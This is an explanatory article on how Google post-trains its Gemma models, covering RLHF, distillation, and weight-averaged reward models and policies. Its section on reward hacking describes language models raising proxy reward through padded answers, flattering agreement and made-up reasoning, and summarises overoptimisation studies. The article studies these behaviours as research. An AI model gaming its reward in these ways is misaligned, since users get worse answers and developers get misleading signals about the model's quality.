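# How Google post-trains Gemma: teacher distillation and weight-averaged reward models

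## What must post-training do, and how does it go wrong?

Gemma is a family of open-weight language models from Google DeepMind. Anyone can download their weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine what a model outputs, and run or modify the models. Training has two stages. Pre-training produces a model that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. Post-training then trains that model to follow instructions. In Google's published post-training recipe for Gemma, a smaller model learns from a larger one and then goes through reinforcement learning, and Google averages the weights of several models along the way.

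Post-training is necessary because predicting text and helping a user are different objectives. Given a question, a pre-trained model produces a likely continuation, which may be an answer or another question, as on a page of exam problems. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the language-modelling objective misaligned for this reason, and their results showed that size alone does not close the gap. Human labellers preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, a post-trained model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward-based training, adds that pre-training alone leaves models weak at deep reasoning and hard to adapt to different task goals.

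### Learning from examples and from preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote the kind of responses the developers wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to reproduce such responses on about 13,000 prompts. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on chosen text. However, somebody has to write every response, and the training doesn't show the model which of two acceptable responses is better.

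Distillation replaces the human writer with a larger model, the teacher. A smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible output, including the unlikely ones. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) calls these probabilities soft targets and recommends adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the student towards the correct answer.

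Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies the comparison that SFT lacks. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of a next-token prediction. For each pair, training minimises

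loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Underneath lies an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model: the difference between two scores equals the log odds that a labeller will prefer the first response.

Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would push the preferred score up and the rejected score down about four and a half times as hard. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and adding ten points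 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

Reinforcement learning then trains the SFT model against this score. The model in training, now called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ anchor)

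where y is the policy's response. The first term pulls the policy towards high scores. The second is a penalty for drifting from the anchor, which for InstructGPT was the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: over the policy's own responses, it averages the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the anchor's. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. If the policy makes a response ten times likelier than the anchor did, the logarithm is 2.3, and at a β of 0.1 that response must earn 0.23 points of extra reward to pay for the change.

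Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that over-optimisation in this setting can produce models that output nonsensical text. But a heavy penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, because it keeps the policy close to the anchor.

### Reward hacking

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model can raise its measured reward by exploiting the reward model's flaws, without doing what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the common forms in language models, including padded answers, flattering agreement with the user and made-up reasoning.

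Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

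The experiments optimised against the reward model using reinforcement learning, mostly with the KL penalty switched off, and best-of-N sampling. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the one that the reward model scores highest is kept. This improves the answers without changing the policy's weights, but uses more computation for every prompt.

With either method, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = a/(2b), and past d = a/b the optimised policy has a lower gold score than the starting policy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of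 N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

One riddle from the study, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the effect on a small scale. Among ten responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and the clean curve appears only in averages. Among 30,000 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold model can therefore also make mistakes, and the study does not account for any difference between a label and what a person actually wanted.

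Larger proxies and more training pairs both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything, and a typical loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In this set-up, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was no better than without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty can limit the damage from a flawed reward model but cannot make up for the flaws, which is a reason to work on the reward model itself.

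Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extrapolation. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training pairs. The proxy will then score rambling answers highly even at lengths where the pattern no longer holds, and optimisation will move the policy towards those lengths. Random error in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it. For example, if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy score.

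*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that proposes averaging several reward models into one, stresses two causes of reward hacking. One is that the policy drifts away from the kind of text labellers compared, because they compare responses before reinforcement learning starts and each update can move the policy further from them. A reward model may give more extreme scores on unfamiliar text, and those scores pull the policy even further away.

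The other cause is inconsistent labels. Tired labellers fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points or politeness, and people want different things. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ramé and colleagues cite that figure as low, whereas Ouyang and colleagues called it "quite high" and noted that researchers in an earlier summarisation project had agreed only 73% of the time. Both descriptions are fair, because the figure may be close to the highest achievable for such a task but still means that a second labeller would reverse more than a quarter of the pairs.

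In the 2022 experiment, the gold model always labeled the response it scored higher as preferred, so the labels were consistent, but the gold score still peaked and then fell. Drift with an imperfect proxy is therefore enough to cause reward hacking, though inconsistent labels can make it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later extended and qualified the curve in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeating the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Beyond the point where the two are equal, further drift brings no reliable gain. This limit is hard to raise because it depends on the logarithm. By the simplest reading of the formula, doubling the drift that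 300,000 comparisons can support would take 90 billion comparisons.

The same pattern appears when the reward comes from a checklist of written criteria instead of a learned preference score. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%. But a flawed reward does not have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the responses are still ranked correctly, so using the proxy to choose the best of N does no systematic harm. Errors cause harm when they make bad responses score higher than good ones and the policy can find the bad ones.

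### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

An old remedy for an unreliable model is to train several and combine them. A prediction ensemble runs every model on the same input and averages their outputs, so five models take five times as much compute to run as one. Weight averaging instead merges the models into one, setting each weight to the mean of the corresponding weights in the originals. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

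Averaging the weights of two networks ruins the model for most pairs. Suppose two small networks each have two inputs and two hidden units, and each unit passes on positive signals and outputs zero otherwise. In network A, unit 1 carries the first input and adds it to the output, while unit 2 carries the second input and subtracts it. Network B has the same units in swapped positions. For the inputs 3 and 1, both networks output 2, and averaging their predictions also gives 2. If their weights are averaged instead, each unit receives half of both inputs, but the outgoing weights of +1 and −1 cancel to zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

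Real networks allow a vast number of such reorderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at a one followed by 55,109 zeros. Nothing makes two networks trained separately from scratch arrive at the same ordering.

Starting both from the same random weights does not solve the problem. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of a network from the same random start, varying only random details such as the order of the training images. In all but the smallest case, the error of the networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights rose to the level of random guessing. This rise, called a barrier, disappeared when the copies shared the first part of training and then separated. A small classifier had to share the first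 3% of training, and ResNet-50 about 20%. Two networks with no barrier between them are called linearly mode connected.

Pre-training can serve as the shared first part. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but a clear one between models trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models were also much closer together in parameter space. Two models fine-tuned on clip-art images were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two trained on them from scratch.

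*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) turned this observation into a method. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best result. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the weights of all the fine-tuned models and called the result a soup. Their greedy version sorts the models by accuracy on held-out data and adds them one at a time, keeping each only if the accuracy of the average does not drop. They tested both versions on 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, the image collection used for fine-tuning, and on five test sets with different kinds of images.

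| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on shifted images (%) | Models to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 | One |
| Average of all weights | 79.97 | 51.45 | One |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 | One |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 | Every member |

On familiar images, the plain average did slightly worse than the best single model. On shifted images, it scored 3.6 points higher than that model and also beat the ensemble. The result on shifted images is more relevant to a reward model, which has to score less and less familiar text as the policy drifts. But the models tested were image classifiers, and no policy was being trained to exploit their mistakes.

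The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks a common starting point as the most important factor in averaging language models. Networks without one must be realigned first. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, reorder and rotate the internal parts of both networks without changing their outputs. This removed nearly all of the barrier between separately trained language models with 160 million parameters, but a small barrier remained between models with billions.

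Starting from the same pre-trained model doesn't guarantee that fine-tuned models will average well. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model can settle into a few separate low-error regions, and that models in different regions generalise differently. Averaging models from two of these regions can again run into an error barrier. The greedy soup's held-out check is partly meant to exclude models from the wrong region.

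## What have Google's Gemma reports disclosed?

Google DeepMind has published a technical report for each main generation of Gemma: *Gemma* (2024), *Gemma 2* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). All four are credited to the Gemma Team. They mostly cover architecture, pre-training and evaluation, and describe post-training only briefly.

The table compares those accounts. Besides WARM, it includes two methods from earlier papers by Google DeepMind researchers. WARP averages policies at three points in repeated reinforcement learning. BOND trains a policy to match the output of best-of-N sampling with a single draw. The team says only that its approach for Gemma 4 is "similar" to the one for Gemma 3.

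| | Gemma 1 and 1.1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of SFT responses | People and an unnamed model | Mostly a larger model | No details | No details |
| Teacher | No mention | "A larger model" | A large instruction-tuned model | No details |
| Reward model | Learned from English preference data | A new one, about ten times the size of the policy | Weight-averaged, learned from human feedback | No details |
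| Reinforcement learning method | An unnamed "novel" algorithm | Similar to Gemma 1.1 | "Improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP | No details |
| What the team averages | No mention | Policies | Reward models and, through WARP, policies | No details |
| Other rewards | No mention | No mention | Running code, checking maths answers | No details |

### Gemma 1: a larger model as judge

The first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, went through SFT and then RLHF. The SFT examples were English prompts and responses, some written by people and some by a language model. *Gemma* doesn't identify that model or give the proportions. For RLHF, human raters compared pairs of responses, and the team trained a reward model on their choices using the Bradley–Terry assumption. The team then optimised the policy with what the paper calls a "novel reinforcement learning algorithm". They found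 both stages important for performance but published no figures for either alone.

To choose the SFT data, the team needed a quick way to compare models. For each prompt held out of training, it generated one response from the model under test and one from a baseline model, shuffled the two, and had a larger, more capable model pick the better one. Separate sets of prompts covered skills such as instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. The team used written rubrics, step-by-step reasoning and similar techniques to bring that model's choices closer to people's.

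A high-capacity model played the same role during reinforcement learning. The team used its verdicts to tune hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for a training run, and to "mitigate reward hacking". The later reports' accounts of post-training do not mention reward hacking.

This check resembles the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues, with the judge in place of the gold model. Suppose the reward climbs throughout a run, while the judge's preference for the policy over the baseline rises to 60% and then drops to 52%. The developers can keep the model from the peak, or change the settings and train again. However, the check only catches flaws in the reward model that the judge doesn't share. If both give higher scores to long answers, padding will raise both scores and the run will look healthy. The team doesn't report how often the two disagreed, or what it changed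 when they did.

Google later released an update, Gemma 1.1. In the release notes on its model card, *gemma 1.1 2b it*, the developers credit "a novel RLHF method" with substantial gains in quality, coding, factuality, instruction following and longer conversations. They also fixed a bug in multi-turn conversations and stopped responses from always beginning with "Sure,". A reward model that favours agreeable answers could produce this pattern, but so could SFT examples that begin that way. The developers don't give a cause, so the pattern is weak evidence of reward hacking.

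Neither of Google's two documents on Gemma 1 and 1.1 names the new algorithm. The current text of *Gemma* gives its main human evaluations for version 1.1 and puts those for 1.0 in an appendix, so the "novel" algorithm it mentions may have arrived only with the update. BOND is a plausible candidate, though the evidence is circumstantial. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Gemma policies in *BOND*, and the paper's first three authors were core contributors to the first Gemma report.

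### Gemma 2: a larger model as teacher

Gemma 2 has models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A larger model, which *Gemma 2* calls the teacher, wrote most of the responses used in SFT. The teacher was also used in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies target probabilities for it. The training data still included human-written examples, again in unknown proportions.

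The prompts came from the Gemma 1.1 data and from a mixture of internal and public sources. The team names one public source, LMSYS-chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations between people and chatbots. It used only the prompts from this collection, so Gemma 2 did not learn to imitate the answers that other developers' chatbots gave. LMSYS also ran Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and the team evaluated Gemma 2 there. Training on questions from LMSYS users probably made the training prompts more similar to the Arena's. This is a legitimate way to prepare a model for real use, but it makes the Arena a less independent test of the recipe.

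Reinforcement learning used the same prompts as SFT and an algorithm similar to that of Gemma 1.1. The team describes the new reward model as an order of magnitude larger than the policy and better suited to conversations with several turns. It is unclear how the size comparison applies to three policies of such different sizes, since a reward model ten times the size of the 27-billion-parameter policy would be about a hundred times the size of the smallest. Either the team used more than one reward model, or the description fits only some of the policies.

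A larger reward model is a reasonable defence against reward hacking, as experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest, although their proxy reward models were much smaller. It also takes a lot of compute, because every response the policy generates during training has to pass through a model ten times the policy's size. Averaging the weights of several reward models would not add this compute.

*Gemma 2* reports averaging the weights of policies, but not of reward models. In an overview, the team writes that it averages "the models obtained after each phase" to improve overall performance. A later paragraph describes averaging models from runs of the pipeline with different hyperparameters. The team may have run SFT several times and averaged the results, then done the same for reinforcement learning. The overview could also mean that it averaged an SFT model with the reinforcement-learned model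 trained from it.

The later paragraph cites only "Ramé et al., 2024", which could mean either the WARM or the WARP paper, since Alexandre Ramé was the first author of both that year. The reference list includes WARP and not WARM, so the citation refers to WARP. But it doesn't show that the Gemma team followed the whole WARP procedure. Wortsman and colleagues also averaged runs with different hyperparameters to make their model soups, and the Gemma team doesn't disclose whether it kept every run or dropped the weaker ones.

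Averaging reward models changes the score before the policy trains on it, while averaging policies combines models that have already trained against a reward model. This difference matters for reward hacking. If only one run has learned to exploit a flaw, averaging the policies may weaken that behavior, but if every run has learned the same exploit, the averaged policy will probably have it too. The team said it used averaging in Gemma 2 to improve performance and made no claim about reward hacking.

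### Gemma 3: averaged reward models

Averaged reward models first appear in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025), which covers models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. It describes a reinforcement learning phase based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP, and lists "weight averaged reward models" trained on human feedback among the sources of reward. This time the reference list includes both of Ramé's papers.

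The three methods can work together because each covers a different part of reinforcement learning. WARM supplies the score, BOND changes the policy in response to the score, and WARP combines the resulting policies. This is the natural arrangement, but the team doesn't explicitly say it used it. The team also doesn't describe its improvements to the methods, which could be anything from a small change to a setting to a substantial redesign, so results from the original papers only suggest how Google's versions behave. It's also unclear from the plural "reward models" whether the team made one averaged model or separate averages for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

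Gemma 3's teacher is now "a large IT teacher", where IT stands for instruction-tuned, and the team again calls its distillation method "improved". The team cites the paper on on-policy distillation, which suggests that the student still writes some of the text. But it also cites the original 2015 work on soft targets and a 2018 paper on networks that learn from one another during training, so the citations don't identify the exact method. The report mentions SFT only in its safety section, as something the team uses with RLHF to steer models away from undesirable behaviour, so the source of the SFT responses is unknown.

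*Introducing Gemma 3*, Google's guide for developers (Sanseviero and Schmid, 2025), lists four components of post-training: distillation, RLHF, reinforcement learning from "machine feedback" for mathematics, and reinforcement learning from "execution feedback" for code. The distillation goes from a larger instruction-tuned model into the pre-trained Gemma 3 models, which places it before reinforcement learning. The last two components match the technical report, which describes rewards from known answers to maths problems and from running code. Neither document shows whether the policy trained on all these rewards at once or on one after another. Sanseviero and Schmid also mention model merging, but they apply the term to pre-training and post-training together and don't specify which models Google merged.

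### Gemma 4: a similar approach with a thinking mode

Google released the first Gemma 4 models on 2 April 2026, according to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026), whose data-science agent uses the largest of them. The initial release had four variants, and the technical report, which followed in July, also covers a fifth with 12 billion parameters.

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes post-training in two sentences, apart from data filtering and text formatting. The approach is similar to Gemma 3's, and a "significant difference" is the addition of a thinking mode, in which the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. The report does not explain how the team trained this mode or what it rewarded. It names no teacher, reward model or reinforcement learning method and does not mention averaging. The reference list omits BOND, WARM, WARP and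 the distillation papers that the team cited for Gemma 3.

The main evidence that Gemma 4 used averaged reward models is therefore the word "similar". The contributor list is also some evidence of continuity, since 13 of the BOND paper's 20 authors, including Ramé, are core contributors to Gemma 4. Google probably kept much of the Gemma 3 recipe. But a thinking mode makes responses longer and gives maths and code rewards more to act on, so the balance between those rewards and the human-preference score may have changed considerably.

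### Data filtering

The Gemma reports describe data filtering in nearly the same way from one generation to the next. The team removes duplicates and examples that show certain personal information, unsafe or toxic model outputs, or mistaken self-identification. Mistaken self-identification would include a response in which the model claims to be another company's chatbot, which is a risk when models learn from text that other models wrote.

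The team also adds data that encourages the model to attribute statements to material in the prompt, hedge, and refuse to answer rather than make up facts. The team reports that this improves factuality without making other results worse, but gives no figures for this in any of the four reports.

*Gemma* and *Gemma 2* describe several stages of filtering for synthetic data, while the reports from Gemma 3 onwards describe filtering for post-training data in general. None of the four listed filters is a general check for correctness, so a fluent, polite but wrong answer from the teacher would pass them all unless the mistake concerned the model's own identity. The team may well run other checks that it has not published.

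### What Google has withheld

For anyone trying to reproduce the recipe or judge its parts, the main gaps are these:

- The identity and size of the teacher. A teacher larger than the 27-billion-parameter students of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 cannot be one of the Gemma models released by then. One of Google's Gemini models is the obvious guess, since the team describes Gemma as built from Gemini research, but the reports do not confirm it.
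- The number of models in each average, how their training differed and whether each counted equally.
- The hyperparameters, including the strength of any penalty for drifting from the anchor. The amount of preference data and the size of the reward models in Gemma 3 are also unknown.
- The order of the steps within reinforcement learning and the number of rounds.
- Any ablation of post-training, meaning an experiment that removes or changes one part of the recipe to measure its effect.

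The number of rounds helps determine how strongly training optimises the policy against the reward model. Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of N responses from a policy that already produces best-of-N responses is equivalent to taking the best of N² from the original. In their iterative version of BOND, the policy repeatedly learns to match best-of-2 sampling from a recent version of itself. If every round fully succeeded, five rounds would be equivalent to taking the best of 32 responses from the starting model, and ten rounds to the best of 1,024. Without the number of rounds, outsiders can't estimate how close Gemma 3 came to over-optimising its reward.

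The missing ablations are a bigger obstacle, because the team published ablations for other parts of training. *Gemma 2* compares two 2-billion-parameter models on three benchmarks. The one pre-trained by distillation averaged 67.7, and the one trained from scratch averaged 60.3. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* tests attention layers, image resolution and the size of the teacher in pre-training. The team published no comparable test of a Gemma model trained without averaged reward models, with a single policy instead of an average, or with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in place of BOND.

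Some figures compare models before and after post-training as a whole. For example, the smallest Gemma 2 model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 52.2 to 56.1. These figures do not show how much of the gain came from SFT, distillation, reinforcement learning or averaging. Comparisons between generations do not isolate the effect of post-training either. The team credits its new post-training approach with gains "across all capabilities" in Gemma 3, but it had also changed the architecture and the pre-training data. It also pre-trained the 27-billion-parameter model by distillation, which it had not done for the Gemma 2 model of that size.

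## How does a smaller Gemma learn from a larger teacher?

Google has used three forms of distillation across pre-training and post-training. They differ in where the text comes from and what the teacher supplies.

| Form | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | Where the Gemma Team reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation in pre-training | Mostly people, in web pages, code and articles | Probabilities for each next token | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), all sizes of Gemma 3 |
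| SFT on the teacher's responses | The teacher | The responses | Gemma 2 |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities for each next token | Gemma 2, and probably Gemma 3 |

### Pre-training on the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pre-training, the target at each position is the one token that comes next in the text. If the text is "The elephant is very big", the target after "very" gives "big" a probability of 1 and every other token 0. A larger teacher model might give "big" 0.49, "large" 0.49 and "purple" 0.02. Distillation trains the student to match these probabilities, so from the same sentence it also learns that "large" was just as likely.

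The loss in *Gemma 2* is, for each position,

loss = −Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c)

where c is the preceding text, the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. This is the cross-entropy between the two models. In the elephant example it is lowest, at 0.78, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. It can't reach zero, because 0.78 is the entropy of the teacher's own prediction, a measure of how uncertain the teacher is about the next word.

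For Gemma 3, the team shortened the target by sampling 256 of the vocabulary's roughly 262,000 tokens at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the team then set the teacher's probability for all other tokens to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. If the sample missed "purple", the target would become 0.50 for "big" and 0.50 for "large". The team doesn't explain the choice, but handling 262,000 numbers for each of several trillion tokens would take a lot of computing resources.

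The team used distillation because small models improved only slowly when trained on more text. A model should learn more from each token with a richer target, and the team describes the aim as simulating training on more text than exists. It trained the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models on more than 50 times the "compute-optimal" amount of text, the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

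The team's ablation, which showed the gain from 60.3 to 67.7, used a 2-billion-parameter student, a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 500 billion tokens. The team also measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about held-out text (lower is better). With the same teacher, distillation reduced perplexity from 23 to 21 for a student with 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 with 400 million, and from 17 to 15 with 1 billion. The benefit didn't shrink as the student grew, at least within that range.

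Both tests compare models trained on the same number of tokens, leaving out the computation needed to run the teacher. By a common rule of thumb, running a 7-billion-parameter model over a text takes about as much computation as training a 2-billion-parameter model on it. With the same total computation as the distilled model, the undistilled model could have trained on roughly twice as much text. Distillation is still worthwhile for a developer who is short of text, which is the situation the team describes.

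The team trained Gemma 2's 27-billion-parameter model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. This model, or another of its size, may have been the teacher for the 9B model, since *Gemma 2* mentions a "target distillation from 27B to 9B".

Earlier researchers often found that a small student learns more from a smaller teacher. The Gemma Team suspected that those training runs had been too short, so it trained one student with a small teacher and with a large one, for different numbers of tokens. The student reached lower perplexity with the small teacher in short runs, but with the large teacher in long ones. The team's explanation is that a weaker teacher acts as a regulariser, which keeps the student from fitting its targets too closely, and that in short runs this helps more than a better teacher does.

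This result concerns pre-training and does not imply that a small teacher is better in post-training, even though post-training is much shorter. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a GPT-2 student of 125 million parameters with teachers of 340 million, 760 million and 1.5 billion, and the student improved with the size of the teacher.

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses

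In Gemma 2's SFT, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's responses, so the target at each position was again a single token. If the teacher wrote "big" where "large" was equally likely, the student sees only "big". Over many responses to the same prompt, the frequencies of the teacher's choices would approach its probabilities, but a fine-tuning set usually has only a few responses per prompt.

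The method needs only the teacher's text, so developers can use it with a teacher whose probabilities they cannot see. But it takes a lot of compute, because the teacher has to generate every response one token at a time. For that reason, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) left it out of the largest experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*.

A student trained this way is also never trained to recover from its own mistakes. During training it predicts each token after text the teacher wrote, but in use it predicts each token after text it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Once the student makes an error, it has to continue from text unlike what it saw in training, which makes further errors more likely. Even a student with only a 1% chance of error at each token has a 63% chance of making at least one error in its first hundred tokens.

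Gu and colleagues measured the extra error that builds up for this reason. With conventional distillation, it kept growing throughout the response. When the student trained on its own text, the error was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge an earlier paper that considered the mismatch less serious, but cite several others that found it led to poor text.

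### One step of on-policy distillation

Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a general method called Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD). The reports on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 both cite it. One training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a batch of prompts. With probability λ, the student writes a response to each one. Otherwise, the algorithm takes responses from a fixed dataset. Training is fully on-policy when λ is 1.
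2. The teacher reads each prompt and response. At every position it computes probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
3. The algorithm measures the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's at each position, and averages it over the response.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce that average. It treats the response as fixed, so it doesn't calculate how a change in the weights would change which responses the student writes.

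Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the student writes "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 48". At the position of "48", the teacher puts most of its probability on "42", and the update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. At the next position, the teacher's probabilities show how it would continue after "48". It might correct the mistake, or add 60 and 48 and answer 108. The student now gets practice in the situations that its mistakes create, but the value of that practice depends on how well the teacher handles them, and the student can learn to exploit the teacher's errors.

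Generating the student's text takes most of the time in each step. The teacher only processes text that the student has already generated, which is much faster because it can process all the tokens at once. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), an ordinary step with a 4-billion-parameter teacher took 868 seconds on two NVIDIA B200 chips. Replacing that teacher with three models, one of them twice its size, increased the time by only 20%.

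Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD on T5, an older family of Google language models. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. From the same starting point, on-policy GKD improved the students on average 2.1 times as much as the standard distillation methods did in summarising news, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school-level arithmetic problems.

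On-policy training also needed less data. With 5% of the news articles and none of the human-written summaries, it beat standard distillation that used all of both. In arithmetic, the teacher scored 27.9% and the 250-million-parameter student started at 10.2%. Training only on text the student generated gave better results than mixing in fixed examples.

The experiment closest to Gemma's post-training used 5.36 million instructions covering 62 tasks, and its gains were much smaller. Agarwal and colleagues report that the student improved by 2 percentage points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 1 point on MMLU, where it had started almost 17 points behind the teacher. On-policy distillation may therefore help more with a narrow skill than with general knowledge, although modern models could behave differently from T5.

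GKD can also run at the same time as reinforcement learning. The combined objective rewards high-scoring responses and penalises divergence from the teacher, so the teacher takes over as the anchor. Trained with a reward for factual consistency, the 250-million-parameter student wrote summaries more consistent with the source articles than the 3-billion-parameter teacher's. The Gemma reports describe distillation and reinforcement learning separately and don't disclose what served as the anchor.

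### Forward and reverse KL

Step 3 does not specify how to measure the divergence, and this choice affects which mistakes a small student makes. KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Forward KL averages log(P_T / P_S) weighted by the teacher's probabilities, while reverse KL averages log(P_S / P_T) weighted by the student's. Gemma's pre-training loss equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student, so minimising the loss also minimises forward KL.

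Take the elephant example again, with a teacher at 0.49 for "big", 0.49 for "large" and 0.02 for "purple". Neither of these two students matches it:

| | "big" | "large" | "purple" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Student B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Student B has the lower forward KL, and student A has the lower reverse KL. Most of student A's forward KL comes from "large", a word that the teacher uses often and student A uses rarely. It adds 0.89, which the term for "big" partly offsets. Student B's 33% for "purple" barely affects its forward KL, because forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, which is only 0.02 for "purple". Reverse KL uses student B's own probability of 0.33 as the weight, so "purple" adds 0.93.

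A user would probably prefer student A. It nearly always writes "big", which is repetitive but correct, while student B describes the elephant as purple a third of the time. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters because a small model often can't represent everything that a large one can. A student that could match the teacher exactly would score zero on both. Forward KL pushes a smaller student to cover all of the teacher's options, even if that means giving some probability to bad ones. Reverse KL lets it settle on a few good options and drop the rest.

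*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that recent work increasingly favours reverse KL. It also cites research suggesting that forward and reverse KL lead to the same result after enough training and so differ mainly early on. The difference could still matter in post-training, which is short.

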